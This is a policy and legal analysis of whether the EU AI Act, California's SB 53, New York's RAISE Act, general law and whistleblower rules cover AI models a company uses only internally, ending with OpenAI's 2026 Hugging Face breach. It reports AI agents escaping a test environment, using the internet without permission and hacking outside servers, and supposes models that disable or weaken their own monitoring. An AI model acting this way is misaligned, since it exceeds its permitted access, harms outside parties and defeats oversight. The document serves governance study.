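The AI Act is harder to interpret because, as Pistillo points out, it never expressly includes internal models. Pistillo finds four readings of Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, that could cover them. Suppose a company in San Francisco builds a research assistant for its own staff, some of whom work in Paris.

The simplest reading relies on the phrase "putting into service". The Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The Act doesn't define "supply", but other EU product laws use it to mean making something available. On this reading, the company would put the assistant into service by giving its Paris staff access, even without selling it to anyone. It wouldn't matter that the company is American, because the Act applies to providers wherever they are based.

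Pistillo also considers whether the company has placed the assistant on the market. It might have, even though nobody can buy the assistant, because the Act's definition covers supplying a system for use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment. The EU's deforestation regulation defines that phrase to include use "in the business of the operator or trader itself". Pistillo has doubts about this reading because it stretches the natural meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

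The Act also applies to "deployers" in the EU. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, and the definition doesn't exclude the company that built it. The Paris office could therefore count as a deployer even if every engineer who worked on the assistant was in San Francisco. However, the Act generally imposes lighter obligations on deployers than on providers.

The last reading could apply even if the Paris staff had no access to the assistant. Suppose the assistant designs experiments in California and the company sends the designs to Paris. The Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Output includes content and recommendations, so an experimental design would probably count.

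All four readings require some connection with Europe. A laboratory that works only in California and sends nothing to Europe would fall outside them, however capable its model. Pistillo thinks it is unclear how the EU will interpret "in the Union". A company with a small Paris office could also cut off the office's access to the model and stop sending it results. If it wanted to avoid the Act, it might accept the inconvenience to its staff there.

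### How an unsold model can be "on the market"

Bringing the research assistant within the Act's scope would achieve little by itself. An assistant that writes and tests code probably isn't high-risk, so the Act's heavier duties for AI *systems* wouldn't apply to it. The more relevant duties are to evaluate a model for systemic risk, reduce that risk and report serious incidents. These fall on providers of general-purpose *models*, and Article 2(1) covers those providers when they place a model on the market but doesn't mention putting one into service.

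Pistillo extends the argument from the system to the model using Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. A model can't do much research without tools, permissions and a way to receive instructions, so the company builds it into a system. The company puts that system into service when the Paris staff start using it. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for general-purpose models would then apply, even though no customer has ever used the model.

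Pistillo also argues that it would be perverse for the Act to cover internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them. The Act could then apply to a narrow program that schedules meetings but not to the company's most powerful research model. But legislators don't always close such gaps, and Pistillo acknowledges that some lawyers see the duties on general-purpose models as a lighter version of the duties on systems.

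The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital can help explain a rule but can't itself be one, so a recital is a weak basis for a legal duty. Pistillo uses much the same principle to reject a generous reading of Recital 109, which seems to exempt anyone who merely uses a model for scientific research, whatever its developer built it for. A company could use that principle against Recital 97 too.

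Recital 97 also excludes some internal uses. The duties for models "should in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that the exclusion applies even if the company has built the model into a system.

The European Commission's guidelines have a similar limit. According to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, they treat a model used for internal processes as placed on the market only if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights in the EU. Pistillo cites the guidelines as treating a model "used for internal processes" as placed on the market, but omits this condition. Without it, the guidelines would nearly settle the question.

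The answer therefore depends on what the model does. The Act probably excludes a model that summarises the company's meetings and probably covers one that keeps the company's servers running for customers. The research model falls between these cases. The company could argue that it can serve its existing customers without the model. The Commission could reply that the next product depends on it, especially now that AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. On that view, the more a company relies on its internal model, the more clearly the Act covers that model. The exclusion best fits a laboratory that sells nothing, because it has no product for the model to be essential to.

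Frontier developers may not be able to use the exclusion. Under the same recital, general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the damage they could do. This is a strong point for the defenders, since the most capable internal models would easily meet the threshold for systemic risk. A company could still argue that no obligations are "relevant" until it has placed the model on the market.

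The law is clearer if the company later sells the model. In that case, the Code of Practice's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers the model's whole life, including development before release. Pistillo treats this as a separate question from whether internal deployment triggers the Act. The uncertainty is greatest for models that never reach the market, but a company may not know in advance which models those will be. If it used a model internally for a year and then cancelled the release, it could argue that the duties had never applied.

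### Research on models and research by models

The Act also has two research exemptions that are easy to confuse. Article 2(8) exempts research on a system or model before the company puts it into service or places it on the market, while Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that exist to do research.

The exemption in Article 2(8) would cover the weeks when engineers test the research model and correct its faults. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the Act. But the legal news service MLex (2026) explains that it doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption still applies when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks real computers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told MLex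 that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that escapes.

Pistillo argues that this exemption ends when staff start using the model, because the company has then put a system into service. It is less clear whether the exemption covers all the earlier work (planning, pretraining and later training) or only some of it.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" only for scientific research and development. A model that the company also intends to sell wouldn't be exempt. It's unclear whether a model built purely to improve other models would be, because the Act doesn't define scientific research. A recital contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, which the Act doesn't define either.

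Pistillo borrows a distinction between scientific research and product research from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product research includes developing a new product or improving a production process, and a company can do it in a full-size factory. Pistillo takes two tests from this distinction: the scale of the research and its purpose.

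By these tests, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it would be scientific research. Working out what the parts of a neural network compute would usually count too, as would a model Google DeepMind helped build to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently, or to fix weaknesses in current AI systems through further training, would be product research. Using a research model to help build a company's next commercial model would also be product research, so Article 2(6) wouldn't exempt the research model.

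The analogy is helpful, but neither test gives a clear answer. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is plainly scientific despite its enormous scale. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary published with Pistillo's memorandum, accepts that the Commission might also count AI research on that scale as scientific. Purpose can be just as hard to judge, because a model might discover a new way of learning that looks like pure science this year and becomes the basis of a product next year.

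Companies can also cite a recital to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. A laboratory that built a model only to study AI and sold nothing would have a reasonable case for the exemption.

It is also unclear whether both the model and the system have to be specific to research. A company might build a general-purpose model into a system designed only for science. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so the company could perhaps claim the exemption for the system even though it had trained the model for many other uses.

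### Pistillo's timeline and the Commission's answer

Pistillo argues that all these provisions can be read together as a timeline. The Act doesn't apply while a company is developing a model. It starts to apply when the company puts a system containing the model into service, for customers or for its own staff. A model built and used solely for science remains exempt.

The San Francisco company's tests of the assistant in March would be exempt. The duties would begin in April, when the Paris staff started using the assistant to build the next commercial model. A small model that the safety team had trained only to study deception would stay exempt.

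This reading is coherent and gives every provision an effect. Its main practical weakness is that it needs a starting date for internal deployment, which many companies couldn't give. The San Francisco company could keep calling its use of the assistant a test for weeks after the assistant had begun doing real work.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article for the law and security site Lawfare, also argues that the Act may apply to models that a company never releases publicly, so companies can't assume that keeping a model in-house keeps it outside the Act. Andrš wrote after OpenAI had disclosed that an "internal-only research model" played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face breach, and considers the question especially important for AI systems that build new versions of themselves. Andrš's conclusion is modest and sound, but it still leaves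 companies unsure whether the Act covers them.

The Commission hasn't settled the matter. In September 2026 it told MLex that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as market placement, and that it would assess each incident separately. If testing can count, the Commission's view could be broader than Pistillo's, which leaves testing before internal deployment outside the Act.

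Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain how it interprets the exemption, and thinks legislators would have to update the Act if the exemption proved very broad. He thinks the danger begins when the technology exists, even if the public has no access to it.

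Judging cases separately has some merit, because a meeting summariser and a research model pose very different risks. But a company that has to decide whether to assess its model can't wait months for the Commission to rule on another company's.

### Would ordinary law be enough?

A defender could accept all these uncertainties and still doubt that AI needs its own rules. Companies must obey general law whether or not they have released a model. General law also has an advantage over SB 53, because courts apply a standard that the company didn't write.

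Negligence law is the clearest example of an existing rule that could cover internal deployment. A company is negligent if its failure to take reasonable care harms someone to whom it owes a duty of care. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise find that an AI company had been careless in containing a model, even if the company had followed its own framework and done as much as its rivals. But many American courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could hinder a claim by a victim whose business was only interrupted.

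Computer-crime laws seem to fit the attacks of 2026 even better, though they usually require intent. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, points out that a person who did what OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face would have committed several crimes. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers. Prosecutors can't charge a model, and a company that ran a careless test may not have intended any break-in. Prosecutors would have a better case if managers knew that a model kept attacking outsiders and left it running.

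The same act lets some victims sue, but not over negligent software design, which is roughly what many would want to allege. Victims may also have reasons not to sue. According to the Huxiu commentary, Hugging Face had not publicly pursued OpenAI by early September and was working with it to repair the damage.

Securities law can make information public that AI laws do not. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in its share prospectus that it had met its acceleration threshold. But securities law protects investors, so a company may not have to disclose a danger to other people if that danger is unlikely to affect its finances.

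State attorneys general can sometimes act before anyone gets hurt. Consumer-protection laws let them sue companies that deceive the public, and they can often demand documents before filing a case. If a company falsely advertised that its staff monitored every internal model, an attorney general could sue. But if the company had made no claims about its internal models, there would be no false statement to sue over. Many of these laws also ban unfair practices, though it would be harder to show that a company had treated consumers unfairly through a model they had never used.

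These laws work reasonably well for a sudden accident with an obvious victim. Hugging Face knew somebody had attacked it, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, and engineers could repair the systems.

### Slow, hidden and irreversible harms

General law would be harder to apply to harm that took years to appear. Suppose the research model leaves a subtle weakness in the code that monitors its successor. The successor inherits the weakness and passes it on. Two years later the company sells a third model, which evades its monitoring and destroys a customer's data. The customer might win a case about the faulty product, but would have to trace the fault through three generations of models and thousands of code changes to show that the company had been careless with the first model. The court could easily decide the case without considering internal deployment.

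Companies also have less incentive to be careful when the harm they cause may stay hidden. Suppose an unsafe experiment is certain to cause $100 million of damage to outsiders, but the victims have only a one in ten chance of tracing it to the company and winning in court. The company would pay $10 million on average, so on purely financial grounds it wouldn't spend more than that on prevention. To correct this, a court would have to award $1 billion when the victims did win, made up of $100 million in compensation and $900 million in punitive damages. That nine-to-one ratio is about the highest the US Supreme Court normally allows, and punitive damages usually require something worse than ordinary carelessness.

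Money can repair some harms, such as a hacked server, but it can't retrieve stolen weights once the thief has copied them. A company also can't pay more than it has. If a laboratory with $3 billion and no insurance caused $60 billion of damage, its victims could recover at most 5 percent of their losses. The threat of a lawsuit would give the laboratory no more reason to prevent $60 billion of damage than to prevent $3 billion.

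Courts can sometimes order a company to stop a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone, but somebody first has to bring evidence that harm is likely. With an internal model, the company usually holds that evidence. For other dangers, there might never be a suitable claimant. For example, if executives used an internal model to gain influence over a government, it would be hard to identify a person whose loss a court could compensate.

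General law and AI law can support each other. For example, a published framework helps show which dangers a company knew about, and victims may learn from an incident report whom to sue. Anyone who wants to rely on general law therefore has a good reason to support disclosure rules for internal models.

### From paper to enforcement

A law may cover internal deployment on paper even though lawyers still disagree about what it means. Settled coverage is better, but it still needs an authority that can discover a violation and act on it. The existing rules differ a good deal on all this:

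| Rule | Coverage on paper | Is it settled? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Mostly, though nobody has defined "extensively" | In force since January 2026; only the Attorney General can sue |
| New York: RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers | Mostly, with the same undefined word | Not until 1 January 2027 |
| EU: AI Act | Arguably, if the use or its results reach the EU | No; the Commission intends to judge each case separately | The Commission has had powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 |
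| General law | Yes, mostly after harm or deception | Only partly, because intent and the standard of care are uncertain | Depends on victims, prosecutors and attorneys general finding out |

The defenders are right that existing rules address internal deployment. California and New York require large developers to plan for it, regardless of what they intend to sell. The argument that European rules also cover it is strong enough that a careful company with staff in Europe should prepare to comply. But the defenders' case is much weaker for a California laboratory with no revenue and no connection to Europe.

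Europe's enforcement powers also suit products better than internal models. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the EU's AI Office can't restrict models from the European market and that its greatest power is to impose fines. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict market access. Both are partly right, because under the Act the Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine a provider that refuses. But a company that uses a model only internally has nothing to withdraw from sale, so a fine would be the more serious threat.

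The Commission would have to decide that the Act covered an internal model before it could fine a company for neglecting the model, and the company could challenge that decision in the EU's courts. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may force it to take a position. It was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

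## How would a regulator learn what a company runs internally?

Even a clear law on internal models would achieve little if the regulator didn't know which models a company had. The regulator can learn this mainly from the company's own reports and from people the company has hired or invited in.

### A circular problem

Regulators normally establish that a law covers a company before they demand information from it, judge whether it has complied, and penalize it if it hasn't. Kwon and Casper argue that internal models disrupt this sequence. To show that the law applies, a regulator may need to know how much computing power the company used, what the model can do and how staff use it. But the regulator can demand those facts only after it has shown that the law applies.

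The problem is worst in the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Department of Energy could demand detailed materials from a developer, but only if it knew which developer to ask. Kwon and Casper think a company could violate the bill undetected for years unless an employee came forward or the company released a model.

Outsiders already struggle to tell whom SB 53 covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. Three days later, METR's guide for laboratory staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), also listed Google and Anthropic among the companies governed by California and EU law. The lists don't necessarily conflict, because the EU has a lower threshold and companies don't have to publish how much computing power they used.

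The circularity matters less for finding companies than for finding models. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that few companies can do it, and most of those companies are well known. They must also obey the law whether or not a regulator has contacted them. But a regulator can know that Google trains frontier models without knowing which one its researchers started using last week.

New York's registration duty will give its regulator a list of companies to question, which California lacks. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew the statement every two years. But the statement doesn't have to list the company's internal models, and a laboratory without revenue doesn't have to file one.

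A company that ignored the duty for a year would owe $365,000, which is trivial for a large developer. However, the state would find it much easier to prove that a company hadn't filed a form than that it had assessed a model badly.

### What a quarterly summary leaves out

The quarterly summary of risks from internal use is the most useful routine channel for learning about internal models, because it doesn't depend on a release or an accident. In California, large developers send these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center tells them how to submit the summaries confidentially. New York's regulator will receive similar summaries.

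In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed a draft bill that required companies to publish the assessments themselves on their websites. By September, legislators had replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, according to the committee's later analysis. OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to see them, and the public can't obtain them under the state's records law.

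OES doesn't automatically get the underlying data either. Suppose a company tests its research model 400 times, and the model disables its monitoring in six of them. The summary could accurately state that the company had tested for this behaviour, found it rare and judged the risk low. An official couldn't tell from this whether the tests resembled the model's real work, or whether the model had recognised them as tests. An expert who read the logs might conclude that the risk was high.

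The company would break the law if it made a materially false statement about the risk, but the state would need evidence to prove the violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

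Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers are more positive about the act. They describe its approach as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by Governor Newsom's expert group. Under this approach, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies have the power to check the companies' claims.

The act supports the "trust" part of "trust but verify" better than the "verify" part. OES can receive reports and pass them on, and the Attorney General can sue, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for independently checking a company's summary. The Carnegie writers themselves want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Summaries that nobody can check would also be poor evidence for the later laws that SB 53 is meant to inform.

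### Incident reports come after the event

Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and, from January, within 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The deadline under the EU's Code of Practice is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

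California's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can report through the same system. OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

A short deadline doesn't help if the company thinks it has nothing to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the EU reporting duty is unclear.

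Even perfect accident reports would give regulators an incomplete picture of a company. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators would learn about an accident without having seen the normal operations before it. They would therefore have little idea whether the model had behaved strangely for months.

### What the EU can request

EU regulators can get much more detail about models on the market than about internal ones. Under the Code, a company must give the AI Office a Model Report describing the capabilities and evaluation results of a model it puts on the market. For a model that stays internal, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly the company's safety framework, a "high-level description" of its procedures. The office might therefore know how the company would handle a dangerous model without knowing that the company had one. This could change if the European Commission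 decided that some internal models counted as being on the market.

The Commission can also request further documents, but it needs to know what to ask for. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn, after they disclosed that their agents had attacked outside computers. If a model were quietly corrupting its successor's code, the Commission would have no such reason to ask.

### Outside evaluators need an invitation

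Outside evaluators can see far more than a summary would show. METR, for example, had access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. But Anthropic had to agree to that access and could redact what METR published. An official who reads only the published assessment has to trust METR's judgement, like any other reader.

Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders generally lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are true. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. When they release a model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

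The July 2025 draft would have required more. Developers would have had to disclose how much access the evaluators had, whether they were independent and what they were forbidden to reveal. It would also have banned contracts that stop an evaluator from warning the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk. LawAI found that the enacted law does not protect evaluators from retaliation. An evaluator who reported an alarming result could lose access to the company's next model and, as a result, much of its own business.

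California has started building a supply of people who could do this work. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a statement from the governor's office, one new law sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another creates a register of AI auditors. In November the state recommended making outside checks mandatory, which would need further legislation.

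### How OpenAI's exit agreements became a public issue

If a company sends a misleading summary and lets in no outside evaluators, its employees may be the only people who can correct the record. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had used exit agreements that could stop departing employees from doing so.

William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, resigned that February. He later told a US Senate committee that departing employees would lose all their equity unless they signed an exit agreement. The agreement in effect barred them from criticizing OpenAI or telling anyone about its terms or existence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but admitted that the provision should never have been in its documents. OpenAI then released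 former employees from the promise. Even if the company never carried out the threat, people with most of their wealth in OpenAI shares had good reason to take it seriously.

In June, Saunders and twelve others from OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many dangerous uses of AI were legal. They asked companies to drop agreements that banned criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to let staff go public if those channels failed.

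SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have given Californian AI workers broad whistleblower protection. His expert group later recommended protecting contractors and other outsiders as well as employees. SB 53 began largely as a whistleblower bill. An early analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes only two main parts: protection for employees who reported critical risks, and a public computing cluster.

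### Whom SB 53 protects

As enacted, SB 53 gives different protection to two groups. Any employee can report a violation to a government agency or a manager, and the company can't legally retaliate. According to LawAI, a violation could include making a false statement about risk, failing to report an incident or departing from the company's own framework. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, but doesn't have to be right.

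A smaller group, whom the act calls "covered employees", can also report dangers that break no law. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. They can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with the power to investigate. This protection does not cover reports to a newspaper, so the act grants only part of what the 2024 letter requested.

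Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Nobody knows exactly how many people this includes. LawAI thinks it could cover everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team.

The uncertainty matters for internal models because the person who notices a problem may not work on safety. Suppose an engineer whose job is to make training faster sees the research model copying code to a computer it has no reason to use. If this violates the company's framework, the engineer can report it like any other employee. But if the framework doesn't cover it, the engineer might have to prove in court that speeding up training made them responsible for addressing risk.

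The act protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk before any harm, and any employee who reports a violation that hurt nobody. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, was therefore too harsh when it reported that the act mostly protects employees only after somebody has been hurt. But a covered employee who reports a lawful danger is protected only if they warn of a disaster above the act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. LawAI points out that, read literally, the act wouldn't protect someone who warned of a risk of 49 deaths.

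Large developers must also set up an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report monthly on its investigation, and tell its board quarterly about the reports and its response. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the act for this channel and for requiring workplace notices of employees' rights.

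However, an employee can use the internal channel in "good faith" and still lack protection from retaliation, which requires "reasonable cause". Suppose an employee sincerely reports a suspicion based on one strange log entry, and a manager works out who wrote the report. LawAI warns that if a court thought the log entry was too weak to give reasonable cause, the employee might have no claim under the act, despite having used the channel correctly.

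### Why contractors lost their protection

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors too. Legislators removed that protection in early September 2025, and the Assembly committee lists the removal among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The omission is serious because AI companies often hire contractors to test whether their models are dangerous. The Public Press reports that contractors in the industry often outnumber employees. LawAI thinks a contractor who worked full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few people would want to risk their career on that argument.

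Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that companies feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. Gandhi thought that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers. The act protects only reports made to officials or within the company, so worries about secrecy explain this change less well than they would explain limits on talking to the press. The state can also keep employees' reports to the Attorney General out of public records.

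The official penalty for retaliation is small. LawAI puts the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 percent of the revenue of the smallest "large" developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a stronger deterrent. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The Public Press notes that the act protects pay and benefits but doesn't mention threats to equity like those Saunders described.

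### Protection in New York, the EU and Congress

New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections. *The new frontier*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy experts, lists this as one of the main remaining differences from California's law. New York's general whistleblower law still protects AI workers who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that this law covers contractors and doesn't require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. A contractor who tests models would therefore probably be better protected in New York than in California.

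In the EU, the general Whistleblower Directive applies to reports of violations of the AI Act. It covers contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees, and protects relatives from retaliation. It can protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities have failed to act on a report. But the directive would be of little use to an employee in San Francisco. And because it protects reports of breaches of EU law, the dispute over whether the AI Act covers internal models could make a potential whistleblower hesitate.

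Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would be broader than SB 53. It would protect employees and contractors across the country who reported a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger from developing or using AI. Employers couldn't make workers waive these rights.

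| Law | Who can report | What they can report if no law has been broken | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Employees, but only safety staff for lawful dangers | A specific danger from a catastrophic risk | In force |
| New York: general labour law | Employees and contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
| EU: Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders and others | Little, because it covers breaches of EU law | In force |
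| US: AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | A failure to respond to a substantial danger from AI | Proposed; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless enacted |

### What insiders can see

Employees may know things that no summary would reveal, such as that a test was badly designed, that a manager ignored its result, or that staff had stopped checking the model's work. But a company can divide up its projects so that each person sees only a small part. In Apollo's scenario of concentrated power, the few people with full access to the newest model are misusing it, so there may be nobody else to report them.

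People who see a problem have many reasons to keep quiet. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired from its ethical AI team, told the Senate committee that a whistleblower is "you and you alone against a company making a ton of money". The Public Press cites reports that people who exposed Meta's conduct later faced years of unemployment. An employee may also have a spouse who works in the same industry, or may believe that the company is more careful than its rivals and that a scandal would only help those rivals.

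*SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that the act puts too much responsibility on whistleblowers. Once a model is on sale, the developer doesn't have to tell the state about a newly discovered risk until it has caused harm, so an employee has to decide whether to report it. The quarterly summaries weaken this criticism for internal models, though a summary could easily omit the detail that worried the employee.

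This difficulty is likely to grow as AI does more of the research. Suppose each employee who sees a serious problem has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 100 employees see the problem, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 percent. If the company automates most of their work and only ten see it, the chance falls to 18 percent. Real employees influence each other, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the chance would still fall substantially.

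Each remaining employee may also see less. Someone who supervises hundreds of research agents can't read everything they do, and Anthropic's staff already checked on Claude Mythos Preview less often than on earlier models. Automated research leaves detailed logs, which could be better evidence than anyone's memory. But the company controls the logs and might use another AI system to read them. Unless someone outside the company can examine the logs, they won't make up for having fewer employees who can describe what happened.

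Defenders of whistleblowing can point to other industries where insiders exposed what regulators had missed. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, had signed a confidentiality agreement, but in 1996 he revealed on television that the company had manipulated nicotine. In 2015 Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker at the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories. Its inspectors found that the Theranos laboratory was putting patients in immediate danger, and the agency later revoked the laboratory's certificate.

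These cases are good evidence that a few insiders can expose a powerful company, but weaker evidence that regulators can rely on whistleblowers, because nobody can count the unreported scandals. The Theranos case also depended on inspectors with the authority to enter the laboratory and the expertise to recognise bad practice. California's Attorney General could receive an equally good letter about an AI model, but SB 53 doesn't provide inspectors to investigate the claims.

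American safety laws also often protect more whistleblowers than SB 53 does. The Public Press compared SB 53 with the federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways, industries where companies also have trade secrets. Those laws cover employees and contractors who report hazards before anyone gets hurt.

### Who reads the reports?

California's first official figures are due in January 2027, when OES must begin annual reports on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed and the Attorney General must begin annual reports on what covered employees have reported. Both will give only anonymised totals. The act doesn't require a similar public report on the internal-use summaries, even though a large developer on the standard schedule would have sent three of them by the end of September 2026. New York and Illinois can't have received any reports under their laws yet, because those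 laws don't take effect until January 2027.

OES mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. LawAI argues that OES and the Attorney General both need specialists to evaluate reports about AI, as well as clearer powers. OES has no clear authority to make a company change its behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law. A covered employee could therefore lawfully report a danger that neither office has clear power to act on.

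According to the Carnegie study, how California sorts incident reports and how much detail it requires in companies' frameworks will shape its oversight for years. The later jobs of the study's contributors also illustrate how hard it is to hire people who can do this work. Of its thirteen writers, one has since joined OES and another Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI.

The EU has a larger team but more to supervise. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more to help with enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and they should concentrate on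 the few companies with the most capable models.

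## Did the law reach the 2026 Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the attack mainly to an "internal-only research model" comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol, which OpenAI had released by late August, also took part. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, but it hadn't asked them to attack another company.

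OpenAI reported the breach to European regulators. California's emergency office says the company had no duty to report it to the state, although OpenAI is based in San Francisco and California's law was the only one of its kind in force in the United States.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

In late May an internal OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the company's network. Staff on call traced it to the agents and decided that the test didn't need to stop.

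The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the hack had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert followed on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and told the public a day later. It has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

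The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account at another service. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. There is no sign that anyone died or was injured, or that the damage approached $1 billion.

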